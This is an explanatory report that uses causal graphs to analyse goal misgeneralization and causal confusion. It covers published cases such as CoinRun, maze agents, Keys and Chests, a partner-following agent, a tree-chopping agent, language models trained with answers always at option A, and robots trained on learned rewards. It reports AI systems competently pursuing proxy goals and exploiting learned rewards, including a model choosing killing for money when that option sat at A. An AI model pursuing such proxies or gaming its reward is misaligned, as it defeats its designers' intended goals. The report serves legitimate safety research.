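# Causal models of distribution shift and goal misgeneralization

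## What is goal misgeneralization, and why describe it with causal models?

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of machine-learning systems in which a trained agent stays competent under new conditions but pursues an unintended goal. The designers gave correct feedback throughout training, but both the intended goal and another goal called for nearly the same behaviour in the situations that training covered. The agent's behaviour came to serve the unintended goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues describe their experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) as the first demonstrations of the failure. They took its name from Shah, Varma and colleagues, whose *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extended the idea to other kinds of learning. In the best-known experiment, an agent learned to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video-game level. When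 the experimenters moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

A causal model describes mathematically which quantities in a system produce which others. Goal misgeneralization begins with two things that occur together in training, such as the coin and the end of the level, but later separate. A causal model helps researchers work out what follows from such a change, when one part of a system changes and the rest does not.

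### Policies, rewards and deployment

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. An agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Its policy gives the probability of each available action, given what it observes. A policy's return is the total reward it collects in one run, usually with later rewards counting for less. Its expected return is the average of that total over chance events.

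A reward function is a rule that assigns numerical rewards. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses "goal" and "reward function" as synonyms. This is useful because it lets us write down and score "a different goal". The intended goal is the reward function that the designer trained on and wants pursued. A proxy goal is a different reward function that calls for nearly the same behaviour in training.

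Training adjusts the policy to raise its expected return over a collection of situations, which researchers often call levels, after the video games they work with. Deployment is the use of the policy afterwards. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) assume for simplicity in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that learning stops when deployment begins. Some real systems keep learning during use, but the assumption makes it easier to see how the change in conditions affects a fixed policy.

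That change of conditions is a distribution shift, which means any difference between training and deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat it as a change in how often each level appears. In most training levels, an agent can pursue the proxy and still do as well as possible on the intended goal. In a distinguishing level, an agent that pursues the proxy scores badly on the intended goal. The shift is dangerous when distinguishing levels are rare in training and common in deployment.

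### Losing the goal and losing the capability

Many trained agents fail in new conditions through incompetent behaviour that serves no goal well, such as getting stuck in a corner or walking in circles. This is called a capability failure. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trace the distinction between capability failures and goal misgeneralization to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who in 2018 separated "benign" failures to generalize, in which the agent stops behaving capably, from "malign" ones, in which it capably pursues an unintended objective.

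Shah and colleagues produced both failures in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in a particular order by following an expert bot. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they left its view alone but replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe them. An agent that did nothing or acted at random would usually have earned 0 or 1, but this one scored well below zero because it was competent at following the wrong bot.

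Ngo and colleagues give another reason to distinguish capability failures from goal misgeneralization. Suppose an agent plans with two learned components, one that predicts the consequences of its actions and one that predicts the reward for each outcome. Better predictions of consequences would probably reduce capability failures. But if the reward component is systematically wrong, the same improvement can make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent plans more effectively towards the wrong outcome. A developer who knows only that an agent scored badly, and responds with whatever usually helps generalization, may therefore make the problem worse.

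Recent evidence from mazes suggests that agents can behave coherently outside their training conditions. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given shape and colour, then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. The training rewards did not determine these choices. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, and the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs they had held back. However, these were small agents in 8-by-8 mazes, and a consistent preference is not necessarily a wrong one.

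Goal misgeneralization does not require an agent to want anything. Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to an agent when its behaviour can be viewed as performing some task well, and they explicitly do not require the agent to represent that task internally.

### A correct reward is not enough

Goal misgeneralization is easy to confuse with an older problem, reward misspecification. Ngo and colleagues call a reward function misspecified to the extent that its rewards fail to match the designer's preferences. In their example, human judges trained a simulated claw to grasp a ball. The policy learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, and the judges rewarded it because the claw looked like it was grasping the ball.

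The coin agent's reward, by contrast, matched the intended goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the agent received its reward if and only if it collected the coin. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between a developer supplying an imperfect stand-in for the intended goal and a model drawing the wrong general lesson from its training data.

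Scoring the unwanted behaviour with the designers' reward function separates the cases in principle. The claw's trick scores high, so the reward needs repair, whereas running past the coin scores zero, so the reward function was already right and rewriting it would not help. Training needed more levels in which running past the coin reduced the agent's reward. This check requires a reward function that also applies to levels the agent never saw in training. If we have only the rewards given during training, and the coin was always at the end of the level, then "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit those rewards equally well.

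*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that the two faults can also occur together, when a designer specifies the goal imperfectly and the agent then generalizes badly from that imperfect version.

### Causes, correlations and interventions

Most machine learning fits statistical associations, which can predict observations well even when they are useless for predicting the effects of an intervention. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) gives the example of storks. The number of storks is a reasonable predictor of human birth rates in Europe, but changing the stork population would not change the birth rate. Perhaps a common cause, such as economic development, affects both. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that whenever two quantities are statistically dependent, a common cause explains the dependence, and that this cause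 may be one of the two quantities. Data on storks and births alone are not enough to tell whether storks bring babies, babies attract storks, or something else drives both, so a causal model contains information that the statistics lack.

The usual form is the structural causal model. It is a set of variables, each computed from its direct causes, called its parents, and an independent noise term:

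X_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i)

Here PA_i stands for the parents of X_i and U_i for the noise. The sign := means that the right-hand side produces the left. The rule that produces a variable is called its mechanism. The causal graph has an arrow from each parent to its child and must contain no loops.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a gas grill. The gas level depends on the connection and the knob, the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame and whether anyone has put the meat on. Suppose the knob is at high, but someone overrides the burner and sets the flame to low by other means, such as kerosene and a match. The modeller replaces the equation for the flame with "flame = low" and leaves every other equation alone. The meat comes out rare and the knob stays at high, because effects follow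 the model's arrows, which run only from cause to effect.

An intervention, written do(x), sets a variable to a value from outside, in place of its usual mechanism. In the graph, this removes all arrows into that variable. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) stresses that the probability of y after an intervention, P(y | do(x)), differs fundamentally from the probability of y after merely observing x, P(y | x). For example, open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop the rain.

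An intervention can set a variable to a fixed value, but it can also replace the variable's mechanism with a different one, which is how causal models represent a distribution shift. Schölkopf and colleagues treat any real distribution as the product of its causal mechanisms, so a change in the distribution must come from a change in at least one mechanism. For example, Austrian and Swiss weather stations record different temperatures because they stand at different altitudes, but the physical process by which altitude affects temperature is nearly the same in both countries. Schölkopf and colleagues also conjecture that small shifts usually change only a few mechanisms, though the mathematics does not guarantee this. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) also represents distribution shifts as interventions in causal influence diagrams, which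 are causal graphs with separate nodes for chance events, decisions and utility.

*Final models* (2023) calls a correlation spurious when the causal model that explains it has no directed path (a route along the arrows) from one variable to the other. The correlation between storks and births would qualify if economic development drove both. This definition excludes the correlation in the coin game, where the program that builds the training levels puts the coin where the level ends. The end of the level determines the coin's position, but an agent that relies on the connection will still go wrong. A broader definition suits distribution shift better, in which a spurious correlation is an association in the training data that disappears when some other mechanism changes.

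### The coin-and-wall model

The coin-and-wall model is a small invented example that makes all this computable by reducing the coin game to a single decision. Nobody has trained an agent on it, and every figure given for it was calculated from the definitions for this report rather than taken from published work. In each level, the agent starts in the middle, with a wall on either the left or right side and a coin on either the left or right side.

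- W, the side of the wall, is left or right with equal chance.
- C, the side of the coin, equals W in 98% of training levels and is the opposite side in the other 2%.
- X stands for the obstacles, which arise independently of everything else.
- A, the action, is left, right or stay. The agent chooses it after seeing both W and C.
- Z, the end point, is the place the agent reaches, given A and X.
- R, the reward, is 1 if Z equals C and 0 otherwise.

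The arrows follow from the definitions: W → C, W → A, C → A, A → Z, X → Z, Z → R and C → R. For now, the obstacles are always passable, so an agent that heads for a side reaches it, and an agent that stays remains in the middle.

Seeing and doing differ even in the training levels. If we see the coin on the right, the wall is also on the right with probability 0.98. If we place the coin on the right ourselves, the probability that the wall is on the right stays at 0.50, because no arrow runs from C to W. Seeing and doing agree in the other direction. Whether we see the wall on the right or put it there, the coin is on the right with probability 0.98, as long as the training mechanism for C is in force.

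We can compare three policies. The coin-seeker goes to C, and the wall-seeker goes to W. The memoriser walks to the coin when C equals W and stays put otherwise, as if it had stored responses only for the two common layouts and not for the two rare ones. Citing earlier work, Langosco and colleagues note that reinforcement-learning algorithms tend to memorise simple action sequences when the training environment is not diverse enough, and that these sequences fail under a distribution shift.

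At deployment, one mechanism changes: C becomes independent of W and is left or right with equal probability, so the arrow W → C disappears. The wall and the coin are each on either side as often as before, so you couldn't detect the shift by counting either one alone. However, the share of levels with the coin and wall on opposite sides rises from 2% to 50%. With one decision per level, the expected return is the probability of reaching the coin.

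| Policy | Coin on the wall's side | Coin on the other side | Training return | Deployment return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-seeker | goes to the coin, reward 1 | goes to the coin, reward 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wall-seeker | goes to the wall, reward 1 | goes to the wall, reward 0 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Memoriser | goes to the coin, reward 1 | stays put, reward 0 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

The distinguishing levels, where the coin and wall are apart, make up 2% of training and reduce the wall-seeker's return by only 0.02. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show in general that when such levels are rare enough, a policy that pursues the proxy can count as approximately optimal. A training process that stops within 0.02 of the best possible return could therefore stop at either the wall-seeker or the memoriser.

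The wall-seeker and the memoriser earn the same reward in every level, so no statistic computed from those rewards can distinguish them. Scoring them on a different reward, 1 for ending at the wall and 0 otherwise, would show that they fail in different ways. At deployment the wall-seeker would score 1.00, since it always reaches the wall, and the memoriser would score 0.50, no better than its score on the coin. The wall-seeker is fully competent at pursuing the wrong goal, whereas the memoriser has stopped working in half the levels.

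Both policies have the same causal graph, and the same change to the mechanism for C roughly halves the success of each. They differ only in the rule that produces A from W and C. Can causal tools represent that difference as one between a failed goal and a failed capability? And what evidence would establish which failure has occurred in an agent whose rule nobody wrote down?

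## What do the known cases look like as causal graphs?

The coin-and-wall model links the intended goal to the proxy by having the side of the wall largely determine the side of the coin in training. In some published cases, the proxy is instead a real means to the intended goal, and in others the agent itself creates the conditions in which the two goals diverge. A causal graph of each case shows the link and the mechanism whose change breaks it.

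The original demonstrations are two sets of 2022 experiments, by Langosco and colleagues and by Shah and colleagues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin agent as its example. Neither group drew causal graphs of its experiments. This report reconstructs all the graphs described here, including those of later experiments, from the published descriptions. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to display the failure, and warn that such examples give little information about how likely it is in practice.

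### Two things that a level generator puts together

Langosco and colleagues took their games from Procgen, a collection of arcade-like games in which a program generates every level. In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, must avoid enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. The researchers trained it on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested it with the coin in random accessible places.

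Let G be the generator's plan for a level, E the place where the level ends and C the position of the coin. G is a common cause of E and C, so the graph contains G → E and G → C. In training, the rule for C sets it equal to E. The agent's action depends on what it sees, its route depends on its actions and the obstacles, and the reward depends on whether the route touches the coin. Only the rule for C changes at test time.

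The coin-and-wall model has a direct arrow, W → C, instead of this common cause. Both graphs are defensible because they describe changes made at different times. If an experimenter changes a level's length before the program places the coin, the coin's position changes too, as the direct arrow implies, but if the experimenter moves the wall in a finished level, the coin stays where it was, as the common cause implies.

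Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some training levels. When 2% of levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents missed the coin and ran to the end far less often, even though ignoring the coin would have lost them at most 2% of the available reward during training. Larger shares helped further. They separately counted agents that died or got stuck, using levels where the coin was typically at the end, to distinguish a loss of capability from a change of goal.

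It is less clear whether the trained agent's graph has an arrow from the coin to the action. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see. Even agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it less often than that, so the coin seems to have had some effect on them. But when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm, their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

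Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether the coin agent's internal representation of the image includes the coin. They trained two helper policies on the test levels. At every step, each helper chose between the coin agent's action and an expert agent's. One helper received the raw image, and it chose the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the coin agent's internal representation. It chose the expert less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%), and tended to do so near ledges. This suggests that the representation leaves out the coin. The evidence is indirect, since the representation came from the agent's second-to-last layer and earlier layers may have held more. But it fits another finding in the paper,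 that when the agent could ask for help whenever it was uncertain about its next action, it asked mostly at the far wall and rarely on meeting the coin.

One of the maze experiments has nearly the same graph. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. The corner never moves, so it cannot be correlated with anything, but the routes do vary. The layout of the maze determines the route to the corner, while the layout and the position of the cheese together determine the route to the cheese. In training, the two routes are identical in every maze. At test, the rule for placing the cheese changes, so the routes differ.

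Langosco and colleagues also placed the training cheese at random within a region around the corner, and enlarged the region from size 1 to size 16. The agents got better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Every level in the maze test weakened the link between the cheese and the corner a little, and the corner remained a good place to head for, whereas a few levels in the CoinRun sweep broke the link between the coin and the end of the level completely. The two games may also differ, because in Shah and colleagues' version of CoinRun, training with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins everywhere.

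Abdel Sadek and colleagues built a simpler grid version of the corner maze and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, the mouse kept pursuing the corner until the share reached about 10%, so the 2% figure is not a general threshold.

Shah and colleagues also apply the idea to image classifiers. In earlier work, researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies and deliberately chose only wolf pictures that had snow in them. The classifier then labeled pictures "wolf" whenever it detected snow. The person who chose the pictures has the same role here as the level generator. Shah and colleagues interpret the result as a misgeneralized goal of detecting snow, but Langosco and colleagues consider goal and capability failures difficult to separate in this kind of learning, where a system labels examples rather than acting in an environment.

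### The same link in language models

A language model can misgeneralize from a prompt, without further training. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3. The prompt included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known, and ten sample dialogues in which the computer asked the user for the unknown values and then gave the answer. Every expression in the samples had exactly two unknowns. Gopher behaved correctly on test expressions with one or three unknowns, but when there were none it asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?" before answering.

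In the graph, the number of unknowns, U, is a common cause. The intended rule is to ask U questions. The proxy rule that Shah and colleagues attribute to the model is to ask U questions or one, whichever is larger. The two rules agree when there are one, two or three unknowns and differ only when there are none, which matches the results. The sample dialogues also fit a rule of always asking two questions, but the model's behaviour with one and three unknowns excludes it. Every value of U other than two was a distribution shift, but only zero separated the intended rule from the proxy.

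In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models on 1,266 maths problems, which they had turned into multiple-choice questions with four options. The correct answer was always option A. Besides a reward for using the right format, the models earned reward only for choosing the correct option, so the feedback was always right. The models were then tested on 135 new questions with the correct option in random positions.

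The graph has an arrow from the problem to its solution, and another from the layout rule to the letter assigned to the solution. The reward depends on whether the model's choice matches that letter. Only the layout rule changes between training and test. When Mishra and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on shuffled options, it reached about 67% accuracy and chose A about 33% of the time. After training with the answer always at A, it chose A 99% of the time and its accuracy fell to about 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

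Accuracy that low could also come from a loss of mathematical ability, so Mishra and colleagues compared each model's written reasoning with its choice. In about 29% of this model's test answers, the reasoning reached the correct number but the model chose a wrong option, so at least some of the ability had survived. How much survived is hard to tell, because the rate of such mismatches varies with the method used to measure it. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the rate was 19% based on a check of the final number and 66% with a second language model as judge.

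They also tested the link directly by moving an answer without changing its wording. They asked the 1.5-billion-parameter model to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. It chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when that was option A, and in none when it was option B. This was a single question, but the swap rules out the possibility that the model simply preferred the harmful text.

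Mishra and colleagues present their result as goal misgeneralization. However, choosing A every time takes no skill, so the behaviour also resembles the memoriser's stored responses in the coin-and-wall model. Whether it counts as competent pursuit of a goal depends on the definition.

Shah and colleagues list another language model, InstructGPT, only as a possible case. Its developers had trained it to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps its training contained few harmful questions, so being informative almost always meant being helpful without doing harm. But its developers had told the human raters to put helpfulness first during training, so the raters may have rewarded answers like this one, in which case the reward itself was at fault. We can't draw the graph with any confidence without knowing how the reward depended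 on harmfulness.

### Two features of one object

In their other maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues removed position as a clue by putting the goal, a yellow diagonal line, in a random place in each maze. The agent earned its reward by reaching the line. At test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), not counting mazes where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. It occasionally got stuck in a corner.

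In this graph, the type of object is the common cause of colour and shape. Training contained only one type of object, so yellow and diagonal always appeared together. The test changed the set of objects and forced the agent to choose between the two features. Brown and Young's later maze agents faced similar choices between shape and colour.

In this graph, unlike the CoinRun graph, the arrow into the reward could start at shape or at colour, and training doesn't determine which. The reward for reaching a coin in the middle of a CoinRun level is clear, but the training reward here gives no value for a yellow gem or a red line. The agent pursued the wrong goal if the designer wanted lines, which is the condition Langosco and colleagues attach to their claim, but it generalized correctly if the designer wanted yellow things. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk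 from AI*, considered the known examples of goal misgeneralization few, open to interpretation and harmless in themselves. The doubt about interpretation is strongest for the yellow line.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by using two objects. Their mouse earned a reward for reaching cheese, with or without a dish, and in training the cheese usually lay on a dish. The causal structure is that of CoinRun, because a placement rule puts two separate objects in the same square, although to an observer it looks like the yellow line. Separating the cheese from the dish in about 1% of training levels was enough for the mouse to learn to pursue the cheese.

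### A means to the goal

A proxy can also be a cause of reward. In Keys and Chests, the agent collects keys in a maze and is rewarded only for opening chests, each of which uses up one key. Langosco and colleagues trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, and tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen.

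Let K be the number of keys the agent has collected, N the number of chests in the maze and O the number of chests it opens. The graph is K → O → R, with a further arrow N → O, because the agent cannot open more chests than it has keys for or than the maze contains:

O ≤ min(K, N)

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used 3 keys and 10 chests in the ordinary levels of their version, so every key allowed the agent to open one more chest. Their distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so the first three keys were useful and collecting the other seven only delayed the reward. The rule for opening a chest was the same in both kinds of level, but changing the numbers of keys and chests changed the effect of one more key on the reward.

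There is therefore a causal path from keys to reward, so the correlation between them is not spurious in that sense. If someone had given the agent an extra key during training, it could have opened an extra chest. A learner that somehow relied only on causes of reward would not have headed for the end of the level in CoinRun, but it would still have collected keys. It would also have needed to learn when another key stops being useful.

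The proxy in this case was imperfect even in training, since a key earned no reward until the agent found a chest. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned the proxy partly because keys gave more frequent signs of progress than chests did. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version, the agent again needed around 10% distinguishing levels to learn the intended goal under ordinary training.

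### Another agent's behaviour

The agent that followed an expert bot between coloured spheres is useful evidence because nobody designed it to fail. Other researchers had built it to study how agents learn from one another, and Shah and colleagues describe the failure as one found "in the wild". In training, the correct order of the spheres was random in each run, and the bot sometimes dropped out. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after the bot had gone. It never received a reward for following, although it was separately trained to predict the bot's position.

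Let Q be the correct order for visiting the spheres and B the partner's path. Q determines which visits earn a reward. In training it also determines B, because the partner is an expert that visits the spheres in the correct order. B then affects the agent's action, A (B → A). Rewards do not depend directly on B, so following the partner works only because Q determines both the partner's path and the reward. At test, Shah and colleagues kept the partner present throughout but changed the rule for its path.

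Two new partners changed the graph in different ways. One moved at random, which removed the arrow from Q to B. The other always went to an incorrect next sphere, so its path still depended on the correct order and the arrow stayed, but with a different rule behind it. An agent that understood this rule could have ruled out every sphere the partner chose, but the trained agent followed the partner anyway, and its score fell below zero. A distribution shift can therefore do more damage by reversing a link than by removing it, if the agent is still competent enough to act on the link.

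The agent could observe its penalties, so the graph also needs an arrow from past rewards to the action. In CoinRun, by contrast, an agent that jumps over the coin gets no penalty that could signal a mistake.

### The agent's own effect on its surroundings

In all the cases so far, someone outside the game changed the conditions. Shah and colleagues also built two grid games in which the agent's own actions produced the shift.

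In the first, the agent earned 1 for each apple it collected and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, and when a monster collided with a shielded agent, both the monster and the shield were destroyed. Shields, like keys, are a means to the goal, but only while there are monsters. Shah and colleagues trained some agents on 25-step runs, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested them on 200-step runs. In the longer runs, these agents often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, and they gathered fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step runs. The misgeneralization was partial, since they did not prefer shields in every situation. Agents trained on 100-step runs had experienced periods without monsters and behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step runs.

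The causal path runs from the agent's actions to the number of monsters to the usefulness of a shield. The experimenters changed only the length of the run, so the rules of the game stayed the same at every step. But a longer run let the agent reach a situation that its own success had created.

The second game has no separate test at all. The agent earns 1 for each tree it chops, in a world that starts with ten trees and never resets, and it keeps learning as it acts. New trees appear faster when more trees are standing. With n trees left, the probability that a new one appears is

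r = max(r_min, r_max × log(1 + n) / log(1 + n_max))

where Shah and colleagues set r_min to one in a million, r_max to 0.3 and n_max to 10. From this formula, the probability works out at about 0.22 with five trees, 0.09 with one tree and one in a million with none. Chopping the last tree is therefore a disaster, whereas chopping one of ten costs very little.

A causal graph cannot contain loops, so this case needs a separate copy of each variable for every time step. At each step, the number of trees affects the agent's action, which affects both the immediate reward and the number of trees at the next step. That number in turn limits later rewards. The proxy, chopping as fast as possible, leaves out this effect on later rewards, which the intended goal includes. Early in training, the agent was so bad at chopping that trees remained plentiful, so getting faster was always an improvement.

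As the agent became faster, it cut down every tree in most copies of the world and then earned almost no reward for a long period. Shah and colleagues measured its behaviour on a scale from about 0 for random movement to about 1 for chopping as greedily as possible. Just before the collapse, the agent still sought out trees when only one to three remained. It eventually learned not to chop when there were six or fewer trees, and the forest usually held between six and nine. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out permanently.

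This case fits the definition less well than CoinRun because the agent was still learning. Shah and colleagues handle this by treating everything the agent had experienced up to a given moment as its training data and the next situation as the test. The only mechanism that changes is the agent's policy, so a designer who checked the forest's mechanisms for changes would find none.

### What the graphs share and where they differ

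| Case | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Link in training | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | reach the coin | reach the end of the level | the generator puts the coin at the end | rule for placing the coin |
| Corner maze | reach the cheese | reach the corner | the generator puts the cheese in the corner | rule for placing the cheese |
| Expressions | ask for each unknown | ask at least one question | all examples have two unknowns | number of unknowns |
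| Multiple choice | choose the correct option | choose option A | the correct option is always A | position of the correct option |
| Yellow line | reach lines, if so intended | reach yellow objects | one object has both features | set of objects |
| Keys and chests | open chests | collect keys | every key opens a chest | numbers of keys and chests |
| Spheres | visit in the correct order | follow the partner | the partner visits in the correct order | partner's rule |
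| Monsters | collect apples, avoid monsters | collect apples and shields | shields prevent losses | length of the run, and so the number of monsters |
| Trees | chop sustainably | chop as fast as possible | a clumsy agent leaves plenty of trees | the agent's own policy |

The rule for computing the reward stays the same in every row, although in the yellow line case it doesn't cover the new objects. Something else changes each time, which alters how well the proxy serves the intended goal.

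The rows differ in whether the proxy causes the reward. Keys, shields and fast chopping do so under training conditions. The end of the level, the corner and the letter A do not, and they coincide with success only because somebody arranged the training data that way. The designer of a level generator can look for things it always puts together and place them separately in some levels. But a designer can't separate keys from chests this way without changing the game, so they have to vary the conditions under which keys are useful.

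The graphs also do not determine which goal a model learns. Mishra and colleagues gave all their models the same questions, layout and reward, so a single graph describes the training of every model, and any difference in what they learned has to come from the models themselves. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model ended up choosing A almost every time, while larger models from the same family kept solving the problems and chose A much less often.

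## Why does a learner come to depend on the proxy?

A graph of the training conditions shows which proxies a learner could use, but not why it would use one. Much of the research on that question concerns causal confusion, a learner's reliance on a feature that correlates with the correct output without causing it. Researchers have studied it in systems that copy an expert, in reward functions learned from human judgements, and in agents that learn by trial and error.

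### Copying an expert

Imitation learning trains a policy on recordings of an expert. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the learner fits a function from what the expert saw to what the expert did. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates how such a learner can come to depend on a proxy, using the example of two identical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both networks fit the recordings well, but only the one without the dashboard view drives well on the road. The other brakes only when the light is already on, because it learned to predict braking from the light, which is an effect of braking rather than a cause.

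The extra information does harm because it lets the network predict the expert's braking without learning its cause. The expert brakes for a pedestrian and ignores the light. But braking turns on the light, and a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking now, so the light predicts the expert's next action very well in the recordings. When the network drives, the light depends on the network's own actions instead of the expert's. A network that relies on the light does not brake while the light is off, and the light stays off until the network brakes.

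From the recordings, the learner can estimate P(A | X), the probability of the expert's action A given the observed scene X. To drive safely, it needs P(A | do(X)), the probability of A when someone intervenes to set the scene to X. An experimenter who switched the light on by hand and watched the expert would see that the light has no effect on braking.

De Haan and colleagues produced this effect by adding the expert's previous action to the learner's input in five simulated tasks, including a car on a hill, a hopping robot and the video game Pong. Every policy predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings it had not seen. Yet the policies with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward as those without it, or never earned it. In Pong, they played worse even though they predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

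They also cite an earlier experiment in a realistic driving simulator, in which a policy that received the car's past positions had a lower prediction error than one that did not (perplexity 0.83 against 0.99) but covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions. More recordings of the same kind would not expose such a fault, because the light and the braking occur together in all of them.

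### Finding the right graph by acting

The repair that de Haan and colleagues propose treats each possible set of causes as a hypothesis. If the scene consists of n separate features, each of which either does or does not influence the expert, there are 2^n possible graphs. A list G of n ones and zeros describes each graph, with a one for every feature that influences the expert. A single network then learns an imitator for every graph:

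π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

The symbol ⊙ means feature-by-feature multiplication, which sets every excluded feature to zero. The network also receives G itself, so it can distinguish an excluded feature from one whose true value is zero. Training draws a new G at random each time, so the network learns to imitate the expert from any subset of the features.

The learner cannot tell from the recordings which subset of features is right, so it has to gather new evidence. If an expert is available, the learner acts for a while, then asks the expert what to do in the situations where its imitators disagree most. Otherwise, it chooses a graph, lets the matching imitator act for a whole episode and records the total reward. An imitator that relies on the brake light does badly on the road, which counts against every graph that includes the light. Trying all 2^n graphs would take too long, so de Haan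 and colleagues assume that each feature adds to or subtracts from the score separately, and estimate these contributions by linear regression.

This method found the true causes after tens of episodes for the car on the hill and the hopping robot. It also worked in Pong, where the learner first had to compress each image into 30 numbers, although querying the expert was ineffective in the Atari games. The method depends on having separate features. When de Haan and colleagues used a random rotation to mix the hill car's features, its reward after expert queries fell from −140 to −165.

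The coin game would be harder for this method. A car that imitates badly soon reaches scenes that are not in the expert's recordings, so letting it drive is informative. In the coin-and-wall model, the agent's actions don't affect where the coin is, so letting an imitator act in training levels would rarely expose its reliance on the wall. The most informative intervention in that model is to change the level itself.

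### Learning a reward from preferences

When designers cannot write down a reward function, they often train a reward model on human comparisons. A person sees two runs, A and B, and chooses the better one. Training then adjusts the reward model r to fit these choices, usually by assuming that

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where r(A) is the total reward that the model gives to run A. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy on r.

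Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this procedure on three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. The researchers knew the true reward for each task and used it to generate 52,326 comparisons and to score the final policies, but withheld it from the learner. For contrast, they also trained policies directly on the true reward.

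| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the reward model gave the bad policy a higher total reward than the good one (45.0 versus 3.4 in the reaching task, for example), so poor optimization does not explain the failures. Training had raised the learned reward, and this took the robot into situations where the learned and true rewards diverged.

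In nearly all the feeding robot's runs used for comparison, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the distance to the mouth and the signed difference in position shrank together. The reward model relied on the signed difference, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth. The policy therefore moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun very fast because high speed had correlated slightly with high reward in the comparisons.

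Removing features that had no effect on the true reward helped the reaching robot a great deal. It didn't help with the feeding task, because the position of the spoon relative to the mouth is a cause of the reward. The reward model used the right variable but learned the wrong function of it, so identifying the correct causes doesn't guarantee that a model learns the correct goal.

The feeding robot's success rate also fell, from 97% to 4%, when the reward model could not observe the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth after spilling the food. A policy trained on the true reward with the same limited view succeeded 99% of the time, so the task was still possible. Some kinds of simulated human error made the resulting policies much worse, even though the reward model's test accuracy stayed the same or rose. Tien and colleagues tried penalizing the policy for leaving the situations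 covered by the comparisons, but performance fell further.

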